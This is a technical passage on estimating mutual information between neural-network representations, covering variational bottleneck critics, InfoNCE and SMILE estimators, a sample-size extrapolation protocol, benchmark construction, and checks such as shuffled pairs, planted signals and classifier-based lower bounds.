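In an ordinary separable critic, the code width is the only explicit limit on what the encoders keep. The variational symmetric information bottleneck (VSIB) adds a cost for the information in each code. It comes from Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023), in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, who designed it for learning representations. Abdelaleem and colleagues later built an MI estimator on it. For each x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every code coordinate, and the code Z_X is a random draw from that Gaussian distribution. The encoder for Y works the same way. Training minimises

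L = Ĩ(X;Z_X) + Ĩ(Y;Z_Y) − β·Î(Z_X;Z_Y)

The first term is an upper bound on how much the code reveals about X. The exact MI is the average divergence between the code's distribution for one x and its distribution over all x. The second distribution is hard to compute, so VSIB replaces it with a standard Gaussian, which can only increase the average. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation s, the cost is

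½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats

A coordinate that ignores x can have mean μ = 0 and standard deviation s = 1, which makes its KL penalty zero. A coordinate that records a fair coin flip as μ = +1 or −1 with s = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.31 nats, although the flip contains only 0.69 nats of information. Raising s to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.82 nats but makes the distributions for the two outcomes overlap.

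The second term is the same penalty for Y. The third rewards MI between the two noisy codes, as estimated by InfoNCE or another neural estimator. The factor β weights this third term against the two penalties. Abdelaleem and colleagues used β = 512, so adding noise to the coin-flip coordinate, which reduces the penalty by 1.49 nats, improves the objective only if it loses less than about 0.003 nats of shared information. At this setting there is little benefit to discarding shared information, but encoding private variation still increases the penalty without increasing the MI between the codes.

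If the encoders add no noise and their codes are continuous, the exact versions of the first two terms are infinite, so they cannot guide training. This leaves the ordinary estimator, in which compression comes only from the code width. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes β and the code width as similar controls on the same trade-off.

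Noise in the codes can stabilise the MI estimate, though it cannot raise the codes' true MI above that of X and Y. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this with SMILE, a variant of MINE that clips the critic's scores in the average over shuffled pairs. Clipping reduces the estimate's variance, but the estimate can then exceed the true MI. On 500-coordinate vectors that shared 8 bits, SMILE alone greatly overestimated the MI as the sample grew, while SMILE with VSIB stayed close to 8 bits from roughly 100 samples upward. The noise probably makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual pairs. InfoNCE stayed near 7 bits with or without VSIB, because its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which was 128.

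The original 2023 experiments tested how well such codes preserve digit identity on noisy MNIST, where X is a rotated and rescaled digit and Y is a different image of the same digit on a noisy background. The encoders were trained without labels, and this version of the method also had decoders that reconstructed each image. A linear classifier identified the digit from the codes of Y with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a separately trained variational autoencoder, 90.5% for PCA and 90.8% for the raw pixels. The jointly trained codes came within 5% of their best accuracy at a width of eight, while PCA and the separate autoencoder needed a width of 64.

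The classification error also fell faster with more data under joint training, as n^(−0.345) with n training samples, compared with n^(−0.196) for the separate autoencoder. At those rates, halving the error takes about 7 times as many samples with joint training and about 34 times as many with separate training.

### How much the critics recovered

Abdelaleem and colleagues ran InfoNCE with a separable critic of width 32 on the 500-coordinate vectors described earlier, which share 4 bits of information through ten pairs of hidden variables. With only 256 samples, fewer than the 500 coordinates in each vector, they estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits after correcting for sample size. They used another 128 held-out pairs to decide when to stop training.

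With 16,384 samples, the same procedure gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which is lower than the estimate from the smaller sample and three error bars below the true value. This result doesn't fit Abdelaleem and colleagues' expectation that modest underestimation vanishes as the sample grows.

On the same data, LMI gave 0.65 bits with 256 samples and 1.6 bits with 16,384. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute these estimates to an assumption of linear Gaussian structure, but LMI's encoders are nonlinear. If they used LMI's default of eight coordinates, a likelier cause is that eight coordinates cannot hold ten separate signals, and that KSG performs poorly even with eight.

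When 100 or 500 pairs of hidden variables shared the same 4 bits, even about 100,000 samples were not enough for an accurate estimate. With 100 pairs, the critic failed outright if its code had fewer than 100 dimensions, and with 500 pairs, no code width that Abdelaleem and colleagues tried gave an estimate close to 4 bits.

A short argument about Gaussian variables explains this trend and the scaling rule mentioned earlier. Let K pairs share I nats equally. If the MI per pair is small, the Gaussian formula gives ρ² ≈ 2I/K for each. A real correlation stands out from the chance correlations among K coordinates only if ρ is larger than roughly √(K/N). The number of samples must therefore satisfy, up to a constant factor,

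N ≳ K²/I

Higher dimension hurts twice, because it adds chance correlations and also spreads the same information more thinly.

This is only the threshold for detection. It assumes Gaussian hidden variables, equal MI in every pair and few signals relative to the number of coordinates, and Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet these conditions. It also does not account for learning the encoders. The exact and simplified formulas in their paper differ by a factor of four when the signal is weak, so only the scaling is usable. Even so, in the nonlinear tests with 10 and 100 pairs, estimates rose above zero soon after the threshold for the hidden variables and before the much higher threshold for all 500 coordinates.

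Noisy MNIST is closer to real data. The two images in each pair share only the digit, so their MI is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. The true value may be slightly below 3.3, because a heavily obscured digit can be ambiguous. About 512 pairs were enough to detect shared information, but with fewer than about 4,000 the method underestimated the MI. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the digits forming separate clusters instead of varying smoothly.

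### The estimation protocol

Abdelaleem and colleagues combine these experiments into a procedure:

1. Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic. If the estimate approaches the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or SMILE, preferably with VSIB.
2. After each pass through the training data, also compute the estimate on held-out pairs. Choose the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.
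3. Start with a code width of one and widen the code until the estimate stops rising.
4. Split the data into γ equal subsets, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates over the subsets for each γ.
5. If the averages lie close to a straight line in γ, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they bend, report that estimation failed.

The stopping rule is unusual, because machine-learning researchers normally report results on held-out data. A critic trained for too long learns chance matches in its training pairs, so the training estimate keeps rising past the true MI with no visible change in its rate. The held-out estimate rises and then collapses, which shows when overfitting sets in. But it also tends to be too low, because the critic scores held-out data less well than a critic fitted to that data would.

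This argument explains the low held-out estimate, but it doesn't show that the training estimate is accurate. The support for that is mainly empirical, from synthetic tests in which the training estimate came closer to the true MI. A researcher who wants a conservative figure can compute InfoNCE with the finished critic on a third set of pairs, used for neither training nor stopping. On average, that figure cannot exceed the true MI.

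The last two steps correct for sample size. Suppose the average estimates are 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8 bits for one, two and three subsets. They fall on a line that reaches 4.0 bits at γ = 0. If they were 3.6, 3.4 and 2.6, the line would be a poor description. The protocol measures the bend by fitting

a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ²

and requires |a₂/a₁| to be at most 0.1. In the second case the ratio is 0.43. The researcher then drops the largest values of γ, which have the smallest subsets, and tries again. If the curve still bends when only γ up to 5 remains, the protocol reports failure. It rules out extrapolating along a curve, because if the quadratic term matters, the higher terms probably do too.

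Small subsets also limit InfoNCE estimates. Splitting 256 pairs into ten subsets leaves about 25 pairs in each, so a batch cannot contain more than that, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. This limit falls as the subsets get smaller, so part of the slope can come from the limit instead of from the data.

A straight line does not guarantee a correct estimate. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran the protocol on a standard set of 40 test problems. In two of them, a spiral transformation distorts Gaussian vectors with three and five coordinates, and the true MI is 1.02 nats in both.

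| Coordinates per vector | Small critic, 16 units per layer (nats) | Large critic, 256 units per layer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 ± 0.04, passes | 0.99 ± 0.05, passes |
| 5 | 0.64 ± 0.04, passes | 1.04 ± 0.08, flagged as unreliable |

The small critic's estimates were about a third too low, with narrow error bars. According to the paper's text, the curvature check flags this critic as inadequate, but both of the critic's fits pass in the table of results. For the five-coordinate vectors, the protocol accepted the wrong estimate and flagged the accurate one.

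Another neural estimator, GAN-DIME, had a similar problem on the 500-coordinate data. With 16,384 samples, its curve was approximately straight and led to an estimate of 3.51 ± 0.06 bits instead of 4. Abdelaleem and colleagues count this as a bias that the protocol detects, but they could see the bias only because they knew the true MI. With 256 samples, GAN-DIME gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits and also passed the curvature test, although the fitted line was visibly above the estimates from the smallest subsets. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore added a check for such one-sided errors.

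Extrapolation removes errors that shrink as the sample grows, but a critic that is too simple, or a code that omits part of the shared information, causes an error that can stay the same at every sample size.

### Reading the dependence dimension from the code width

If the critic is flexible enough, the width at which the estimate stops rising should equal the dependence dimension. Gulati and colleagues used this width to obtain the correct values of 4 and 1 in the noisy data described earlier.

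They found that separable critics do not work for this purpose, because an inner product can need more coordinates than the shared information does. In the example Y = X·ε, x² and y² contain all the information the variables share, so the dependence dimension is 1, but the exact inner product above uses three coordinates.

Gaussian variables show the same problem. For one correlated pair, the ideal critic given earlier contains the product uv and the squares u² and v². The product takes one coordinate, and the squares can take one more each:

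g = (a·u, −b·u², 1) and h = (a·v, 1, −b·v²)

where a² = ρ/(1 − ρ²) and b = ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²)). K pairs can share the two extra coordinates, so a width of K + 2 is always enough. In practice the estimate levelled off at K + 1, which was five for data with a dependence dimension of 4. Gulati and colleagues noticed that the learned codes lay on a sphere. For a single pair, they calculated that codes on a circle come within about 0.04 bits of the true MI, too small a gap to notice in a training run.

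The error in the estimated dimension can be much larger. In one test dataset, each variable had a single hidden number, and the pairs of numbers formed eight overlapping clusters around a ring. The dependence dimension was 1, but the separable critic's codes used about seven dimensions. Gulati and colleagues suggest that this happens because the critic's inner product has to represent each roughly Gaussian patch of the distribution separately.

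Their solution is a hybrid critic, which keeps the two encoders but replaces the inner product with a small network f:

T(x, y) = f(g(x), h(y))

With this critic, the estimate levelled off at exactly 4 for the Gaussian data and 1 for the clusters. The critic also needed substantially fewer samples than the separable critic to estimate the MI of the clustered data accurately.

Training a new critic for every width is slow, so they also propose training a single hybrid critic with a generous width, such as 64. They then compute the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of the two codes and take its singular values. The effective dimension is the participation ratio of these singular values, using the same formula as for covariance eigenvalues.

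About 1,000 samples were enough to get the correct answer on both kinds of synthetic data. When the shared signals differ in strength, the effective dimension depends on how it is calculated. Singular values of 1 and 0.2 give an effective dimension of 1.38, but squaring them in the formula gives 1.08, and an entropy-based measure gives 1.57. Gulati and colleagues say there is no prior reason to prefer their choice.

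They also applied the shortcut to videos of pendulums, with two past frames as X and the next two as Y. It gave the expected values of 2 for a single pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, and 4 for a double pendulum. Martini and colleagues trained a two-coordinate VSIB code on the single-pendulum videos, and the code recovered both quantities. Its points formed a ring, with the angle varying around the ring and the velocity varying with distance from the center. The angle is a closed loop, which one continuous coordinate cannot represent but a two-coordinate code can.

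For activations, the levelling point can be misleading in two ways. Very weak shared signals may not raise the estimate by more than its error bars, so they go uncounted. If the MI is high, InfoNCE may also level off because it has reached its ceiling. Suppose two layers share 20 bits through ten signals of 2 bits each. With batches of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits, and four signals already supply 8, so the estimate could level off well before the code is wide enough for all ten. In the single-pendulum test, the estimate approached its ceiling of about 8 bits, although the participation ratio stayed near 2.

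The two variables also need independent noise. Without it, the MI between continuous variables can be infinite, as it usually is between layers of a deterministic network, and the estimate then has no finite true value at which to level off.

### A frozen network as the first encoder

Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested the protocol on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They paired different photographs of the same class and altered each one independently with small rotations, colour changes and noise. If the class could be identified from every photograph, the MI would be log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for CIFAR-10 and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for CIFAR-100.

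They compared an encoder trained from scratch together with the critic to a pretrained encoder with fixed weights. Both were ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The pretrained encoder turned each photograph into 64 features, and only a small network on top of it, called a projector, was trained to produce the code.

With the frozen network, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100, then hardly changed with sample size. When the network was trained from scratch, the estimate kept rising up to the largest samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues call the frozen values an empirical upper bound on the achievable MI, and attribute the low value for CIFAR-100 to the similarity of its classes.

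The data-processing inequality points the other way. Let F be the frozen network and let p and q be the projectors for the two photographs. Then

I(p(F(X)); q(F(Y))) ≤ I(F(X);F(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y)

The critic receives only what F passes on. If its estimate is accurate, 4 bits is a lower bound on the MI between the photographs. It can be an upper bound only for critics built on the same features, and only if the projectors lose no information.

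An estimate can be stable across sample sizes and still be lower than the information the photographs share. Suppose all 100 classes were perfectly distinct in the photographs, but the frozen network merged them into 50 pairs, giving the same features to two kinds of tree, two kinds of fish, and so on. The features would share log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, exactly 1 bit less than the photographs. An estimator could return 5.6 bits from a modest sample and from any larger one. If the network instead sorted the photographs into 16 equally common groups, the estimate would be a stable 4 bits.

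The flat curve therefore fits two explanations equally well. The classes may look alike, in which case the photographs share less than 6.6 bits, or ResNet-20 may fail to separate classes that a better network could. Training from scratch does not show which explanation is right, because those estimates had not levelled off. Even if they had levelled off at 4 bits, the cause could be the ResNet-20 design, which both encoders share.

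InfoNCE's ceiling is not the cause. In a batch of 128 with 100 equally common, perfectly distinct classes, the candidates include the true partner and, on average, about 1.3 other photographs of its class. An ideal critic would therefore give an estimate of about 6.0 bits, well above 4.

A better classifier could test the claimed upper bound. Suppose it named the class of each altered photograph correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors and answers spread evenly over the 100 classes. Its answers for the two photographs in a pair would then agree at least 81% of the time. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, would guarantee at least 4.7 bits of MI between the photographs. Larger networks exceed 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, and the alterations here were mild, so the true MI is probably above 4 bits.

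The estimate for the frozen features could also be too high for new photographs. The weights came from a public collection of CIFAR models, so the network had probably trained on many of the same photographs and their labels. Features usually separate the classes better on training images than on new ones. Using photographs from outside ResNet-20's training set would avoid this problem.

The frozen setup does suit the narrower question of how much information ResNet-20's final features share between two photographs of the same class. Here the 64 features are the original activations, so whatever the earlier layers discarded is irrelevant and only the projectors can lose information. A researcher can check for such a loss by widening the code, enlarging the projectors or replacing the inner product with a hybrid critic. If the estimate then rises on fresh pairs, the earlier critic was missing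 some of the shared information.

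## Tests with known answers and checks for lost information

Nobody knows the true MI between real activations, so researchers test their methods on artificial pairs whose MI they can calculate. They usually build these pairs by distorting Gaussian variables without changing the MI, or by matching real images by class. A good result shows that a method works on data of that kind, but researchers still need to check whether it works on the particular activations they are studying.

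### Invertible maps of simple variables

Butakov and colleagues made their images of blobs and rectangles in the usual way, starting with short Gaussian vectors of known MI and applying a separate hand-designed one-to-one function to each. Foresti and colleagues instead trained normalizing flows to transform Gaussian points into concentric circles, interleaved half-moons and an S-shaped ribbon.

Bending the data makes estimation much harder. At a true MI of 5 nats, KSG's average error was 0.83 nats on plain Gaussian data, 1.87 on the circles, 2.35 on the half-moons and 2.75 on the ribbon. The comparison is rough because these datasets have different numbers of coordinates.

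The recipe fails if the function merges points, because the true MI is then lower than the calculated value. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed two ten-coordinate vectors through random networks with ten outputs each, and every estimator they tried gave a value below the calculated one. They attribute this to the networks, which are not fully invertible. With 500 outputs, the networks lost less information and the neural estimators became accurate. Some of the apparent error in the ten-output test may therefore have come from the networks losing information rather than from the estimators.

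Invertible functions also cannot change the kind of dependence. The ratio p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) for each pair is the same before and after, so data made from Gaussian variables always have Gaussian dependence, even if they look far from Gaussian. Foresti and colleagues therefore vary the starting distribution too. In one of their tests, the two variables sometimes both fall in a region where they are independent of each other, and otherwise match closely. When the true MI was 5 nats, KSG was off by 1.84 nats on this data but by only 0.11 on another distribution with heavy tails. An estimator's accuracy on one distribution is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another with the same MI.

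Even with plain Gaussian data, a fairly short code can be too long for accurate MI estimation. The results below use 100,000 samples, with 2 nats of MI for each pair of coordinates, and are averaged over ten runs.

| Coordinates per variable | True MI (nats) | KSG | WKL | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.93 | 17.79 | 6.24 |
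| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 24.98 | 6.24 |

KSG recovered slightly more than half of the MI with eight coordinates, the default code width in LMI, and its estimate fell when the true MI doubled again. WKL's average looks more accurate at eight coordinates, but single runs had a standard deviation of about 17 nats. InfoNCE plateaued at 6.24 nats (ln 512), its ceiling for batches of 512. No encoder was involved, so all of these errors come from estimation. They would remain even if a compressor produced perfect eight-coordinate codes with this much MI.

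### Pairing images by class

The other construction keeps real data and controls only what the two variables share. Gowri and colleagues draw two binary labels that agree with a chosen probability, then replace each label with a random example of that class, such as an image of a 0 or a 1. If the labels are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits. The images depend on each other only through the labels, so they cannot share more than that. They share exactly that much if each image reveals its label. In general,

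I(X;Y) ≤ I(L_X;L_Y) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(L_X | X) + H(L_Y | Y)

where L_X and L_Y are the labels and the last two terms are the uncertainty about each label after seeing its image.

To check that these terms are small, Gowri and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the labels, and it was right more than 98% of the time. A 2% error rate still allows up to 0.14 bits of uncertainty per label, so this check alone guarantees only that the true MI is within 0.28 bits of the stated value, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. The real gap is probably much smaller for zeros and ones, because a stronger classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly.

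With ten classes, pairing images by class can produce at most 2.3 nats of MI. Foresti and colleagues avoid this limit by pairing images by brightness, which varies continuously. They draw two correlated brightness levels and apply each to a different image. The images have the same MI as the levels if each level can be recovered exactly from its image. On raw MNIST images, MINE was off by 0.40 nats when the pairs shared 2.3 nats of class information, and by 2.30 nats when they shared 5 nats through brightness. Both tests used the same kind of images, so accuracy with shared classes may not extend to other shared features.

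### Photographs before and after compression

Foresti and colleagues found that neural estimators failed on raw CIFAR-10 photographs but were nearly exact on 16-number embeddings from a trained ResNet. They give no figures for the failure. They also tested embeddings of 512 numbers. The errors on the embeddings, in nats, were as follows.

| True MI | KSG, 16 numbers | WKL, 16 numbers | MINE, 16 numbers | MINE, 512 numbers |
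|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2.3 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

KSG was nearly exact on 16 numbers, although it had recovered only a quarter of the MI between 16-coordinate Gaussian vectors. One reason is that the MI was much lower here. Another is that the photographs were paired by class, so their embeddings are independent once both classes are known. KSG is accurate for independent variables, so it only has to measure how often the clusters occur together.

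WKL's error equals the true MI in every row, so WKL must have returned about zero, and a researcher who used only WKL would have concluded that the photographs were unrelated. The same pattern appeared in synthetic tests where one variable was discrete, which breaks WKL's assumption of a smooth density. Embeddings that bunch tightly around ten class centres may come close to breaking it too. On 16-coordinate Gaussian data, WKL's estimates scattered by about 30 nats, so the consistent zeros here probably mean that the software replaced negative or undefined results with zero.

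How the ResNet was trained matters more than any of these numbers. Foresti and colleagues say that they used standard augmentations and image normalisation, but not what they trained the network to predict. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 usually predict the ten class labels. If this one did, the encoder learned to keep the variable that the paired photographs share, so its success is unsurprising. A compressor for activations rarely has that advantage, because the researcher doesn't know in advance what the two variables share.

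The results suggest that the network had already learned the labels of the photographs used in the test. Small ResNets typically misclassify about 5% or more of new CIFAR-10 photographs. If the best possible classifier got the class wrong for 5% of the embeddings, at least 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) of uncertainty about the class would remain, and the embeddings would share at least that much less information than the labels. Yet the KSG, MINE and InfoNCE estimates all came within about 0.01 nats of the full 2.3. A fairer test would use a network trained without labels and evaluate it on new photographs.

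### Should the critic do the compressing?

Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing data before estimating mutual information is worthwhile even for neural estimators. In theory, a critic should learn the relevant features during training, but in their experiments it did not learn them from raw photographs.

Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained accurate estimates on 500-coordinate vectors and noisy MNIST, which is good support for the opposite view, that critics compress the data themselves. But on photographs, their critics gave stable estimates only when combined with a frozen, pretrained ResNet. They attribute this to the prior knowledge that the ResNet had gained from much more data.

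Both groups found that raw photographs need features learned elsewhere, but the experiments don't show that the benefit comes from a short code. MINE was almost as accurate on 512 numbers as on 16, so for a neural estimator the quality of the features seems to matter much more than their number. For KSG, 512 numbers is generally far too many.

Some failures also come from the design of the critic. Foresti and colleagues used a critic that takes x and y together, so a batch of 512 pairs requires 512², or about 262,000, passes through the network. This is why InfoNCE did not finish on raw MNIST. They note that a separable critic would only need to encode each of the 1,024 vectors once and then multiply the codes. A larger critic can also give worse estimates. MINE and InfoNCE both failed entirely on 5,000 MNIST pairs when Gowri and colleagues gave them networks as complex as LMI's encoders.

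Activations differ from pixels because a trained network has already turned its input into features. Gowri and colleagues ran the closest test, using 1,024-dimensional activations of a protein language model for about 4,400 proteins. The pairs shared only information about which of two species each protein came from. MINE and InfoNCE nearly always returned about zero, while LMI came close to the true value. This result favours explicit compression when samples are few, although the MINE and InfoNCE critics were small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. A linear classifier could also identify the species, so the encoders did not have to extract a faint signal.

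### What the tests leave out

The Gaussian data behind LMI's best results are easier than they look. Each vector contains a few shared coordinates. Of the remaining coordinates, half are exact copies of shared ones and half are independent noise. Gowri and colleagues describe this procedure in the published version of the method and in the appendix of their September 2024 preprint, but the preprint's main text does not mention the copies.

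A shared signal is very hard to miss when it is copied across many coordinates. In a vector X with 1,000 coordinates and one shared signal, about 500 coordinates contain that signal, each with variance 6. The direction that combines them has a variance of about 3,000, while each noise coordinate has a variance of 1, so PCA would put the shared signal in its first component. In Y, the shared coordinates appear to have a variance of 3.5 (the printed value, 3/5, would imply correlations above 1), so the combined direction would still have a variance of about 1,750. With nine shared signals among 5,000 coordinates, each signal would still have about 280 copies.

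On such data, PCA followed by KSG should find the shared signals about as well as LMI does. Gowri and colleagues compared LMI with estimators applied to the full vectors, but not with KSG after PCA. Their Gaussian results therefore show that compression helps, but are weak evidence that cross-prediction finds information that simpler compressors miss.

The copies also affect how to interpret KSG's failure at 13 coordinates, because that test used the same kind of data. Of the 13 coordinates, one was the shared signal, six were copies of it and six were noise. KSG usually measures the distance between two vectors as the largest difference in any coordinate, which exact copies don't change. On this reading, KSG failed with only seven distinct coordinates per variable, one fewer than in LMI's default code.

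Other benchmarks have a similar gap. The related hidden variables determine everything in the 500-coordinate vectors of Abdelaleem and colleagues, as the related parameters do in the blobs and rectangles of Butakov and colleagues. Images paired by class have plenty of private variation, such as handwriting style, but class is one of the most visible differences between them.

Few tests combine a weak shared signal with strong private variation, the case in which compressors trained on one variable are most likely to fail. The linear experiments in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* do, with up to 30 private signals per variable. The test by Gowri and colleagues on symmetric dependence does so only partly. They added private coordinates until every estimator failed, but those coordinates were not much stronger than the shared ones, and the dependence was unusually hard to detect even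 without them.

A suitable test uses two variables, each with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates. Twenty of these are private to each variable and have variance 10. One is shared, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the variables, and the other 979 are noise with variance 0.1. The true MI is 0.83 nats. PCA with a code width of eight would keep only private coordinates and lose all the MI. LMI's loss function gives the shared coordinate a weight of 1.81 and each private one a weight of 10, so its encoders should lose the shared coordinate too. Training a critic on the pairs doesn't favor the private coordinates, although the critic would need enough samples to find the shared one.

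### Shuffled pairs and separate samples

The simplest check for spurious information in real activations is to shuffle the pairs, so that each x comes with the y of another input chosen at random. The true MI is then zero, so an estimate well above zero reveals overfitting or a biased estimator. Gowri and colleagues did this with activations for interacting proteins. Over 20 shuffles, both the mean and the standard deviation of the estimates were below 0.05 bits.

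The researcher has to shuffle before training the encoders, because shuffling finished codes tests only the estimator and would miss encoders that had memorised accidental matches. The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If the real estimate is higher than all 20 shuffled ones, the probability of this by chance is 1/21, or about 5%.

Shuffling cannot detect lost information, because an encoder that mapped every activation to zero would also pass. Passing also doesn't show that the estimator is accurate when the MI is high. KSG is close to unbiased for independent variables, but in the Gaussian test above it estimated 8.9 nats when the true MI was 16.

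Training the encoders on one sample and running the estimator on another prevents much of the same problem. A researcher can see how large the problem was by running the estimator on both samples. If the estimate is 3 nats on the training pairs and 2 on the fresh pairs, the encoders have probably overfitted, and only the second estimate is usable. Pairs used to decide when to stop training also count as training pairs.

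With language models, the data should be split by document rather than by token. Neighbouring tokens in one text often have similar activations, so a random split of tokens would put near-duplicates on both sides. Near-duplicates within the estimation set can also distort KSG estimates, because two tokens from the same passage may be close in both x and y for reasons largely unrelated to the dependence of interest. Keeping only one token per document avoids this but leaves fewer samples.

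Using separate samples does not recover information that the encoders discarded, and neither does repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes. Widening the code helps only if the wider code retains that information.

### Planting a weak signal

Researchers can test for lost information by adding some of their own and seeing whether the method finds it. Draw pairs of Gaussian numbers (a, b) with correlation 0.9, independent of the activations. Append a to each x and b to each y as one extra coordinate, scaled to the variance of interest. Independent contributions to MI add up, so the true MI rises by exactly 0.83 nats:

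I(X,a;Y,b) = I(X;Y) + I(a;b)

The experimenter then trains the encoders, computes the estimate, and repeats the whole procedure with the b values shuffled. Shuffling removes the planted MI but leaves each variable's distribution unchanged, so the two estimates should differ by 0.83 nats. If they are 2.55 and 2.50, the method has detected only 0.05 of the 0.83 nats and would probably also miss a natural signal of the same strength. Repeating the test at several variances shows how weak a signal can be before the method misses it.

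Adding the signal a to an existing coordinate, instead of appending it as a new one, would mix it with whatever that coordinate already contains, and the increase in MI would no longer be known. If the method standardises coordinates, the researcher should do that before appending the signal, because standardising afterwards would raise the weak signal to the same variance as everything else. Because training runs vary, a difference of a few tenths of a nat means little without several repetitions.

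When the estimate misses a known signal, either an encoder or the estimator may have failed. To find out which, the researcher can train one regression to predict a from the code of x and another to predict b from the code of y, then test both on new samples. If both predict well, the encoders kept the signal and the estimator missed it. If one predicts poorly, that variable's encoder is the more likely cause.

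Finding the planted signal is weaker evidence than missing it, because it shows only that the method can detect a linear, Gaussian signal in a single direction. Natural signals may be nonlinear or spread over many weak directions. The researcher can also plant harder signals, such as the earlier example Y = X·ε with four possible values of X, which has about 0.43 nats of MI that LMI's cross-decoders cannot detect.

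### A predictor on the uncompressed activations

When Y is a class label L, a classifier can prove that an estimate is too low. Train it on the full activations and measure its cross-entropy on new examples, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct class. On average this cannot be less than H(L | X), the uncertainty that really remains about the label. The excess is the divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones. Therefore

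H(L) − cross-entropy ≤ H(L) − H(L | X) = I(X;L)

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so H(L) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the classifier's cross-entropy is 0.30 bits, the activations and the label share at least 3.02 bits. An estimate of 1.9 bits from the codes is then at least 1.1 bits too low for the activations. A poor classifier still gives a valid bound, but a weaker one.

The bound is estimated from a finite test set. If cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 1 bit across 10,000 independent test examples, the standard error is 0.01 bits, far too small to explain a gap of 1.1 bits. Units are a more likely source of mistakes, because most software reports cross-entropy in nats. The 0.30 bits would appear as 0.21, and subtracting that from 3.32 bits would overstate the bound.

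Overconfident classifiers can have a high cross-entropy despite being accurate. Rescaling their confidence using a separate set of examples often tightens the lower bound on mutual information. If only the accuracy is available, Fano's inequality still gives a lower bound. For ten equally common classes, 95% accuracy implies at least 2.88 bits of mutual information.

The check can show that an estimate is too low, but not that it is accurate. If the classifier had reached a cross-entropy of only 1.5 bits, the bound would be 1.82 bits. An estimate of 1.9 bits would be consistent with that bound even if the true MI were 3 bits and both methods had missed some of it. To find out why an estimate is too low, the researcher can train the same kind of classifier on the codes. If it reaches a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits, the codes contain at least 2.92 bits about the label, so most of the error must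 come from the estimator. If it reaches only 1.4 bits, the encoder has probably lost information, although a better classifier might still find some of it in the codes.

When Y is another layer's activations, its entropy is usually unknown, so the subtraction does not work directly. The researcher can instead compute a discrete label from Y, for instance which of 16 clusters it falls into, and predict that label from X. Since the label f(Y) is a function of Y, the data-processing inequality gives

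H(f(Y)) − cross-entropy ≤ I(X;f(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y)

With 16 clusters, this test can give a lower bound of at most 4 bits, which is enough to show that an estimate of 1 or 2 bits is too low. The researcher should choose the clusters without looking at the test pairs. It is better to cluster the full Y than its code, because the code may already have lost the information being tested for.

### Feeding reconstructions back into the network

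Researchers can also test an autoencoder or PCA by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions from the code, running the remaining layers, and comparing the outputs with the originals. As with the sparse autoencoders described earlier, a rise in loss is a warning sign but not a measure of lost MI.

The test can still give a lower bound on the MI between the code and the label. The decoder and the remaining layers together form a classifier that sees only the code, provided that no connection bypasses the replaced layer. Suppose the network's cross-entropy in the ten-class example rises from 0.30 bits with the original activations to 0.90 bits with the reconstructions. The codes then contain at least 3.32 − 0.90 = 2.42 bits about the label. If an estimator gives 1.9 bits from those codes, at least 0.52 bits of the shortfall must be estimation error. The encoder may have caused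 some or all of the rest.

When the activations at one token of a language model are replaced, attention can still recover the missing information from the intact activations at earlier tokens. A small rise in loss may therefore be weak evidence of how much information the code preserves. Replacing the activations at every token prevents this, but the resulting bound applies to all the codes in the text together, not to any single one.

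The code can lose information even when the outputs are unchanged. For example, if a layer encodes the font of a scanned digit but the classifier never uses it, an encoder could discard the font without affecting the outputs. An estimate of the MI between that layer and the font, computed from the code, would then be close to zero, and only a predictor trained on the uncompressed activations would show that the layer encoded the font.

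## What has been measured in neural networks this way

Much of the interest in measuring MI inside neural networks goes back to 2017, when Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that, during training, a layer first gains information about the label (the fitting phase) and then loses information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label (the compression phase). They suggested that compression is why trained networks work well on new data.

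### The dispute over fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied a small network that sorted 12-bit inputs into two classes. Its five hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and estimated each layer's mutual information (MI) with the input and with the label during training. Researchers call a plot of one against the other an information plane. The MI with the label rose quickly, and then the MI with the input slowly fell.

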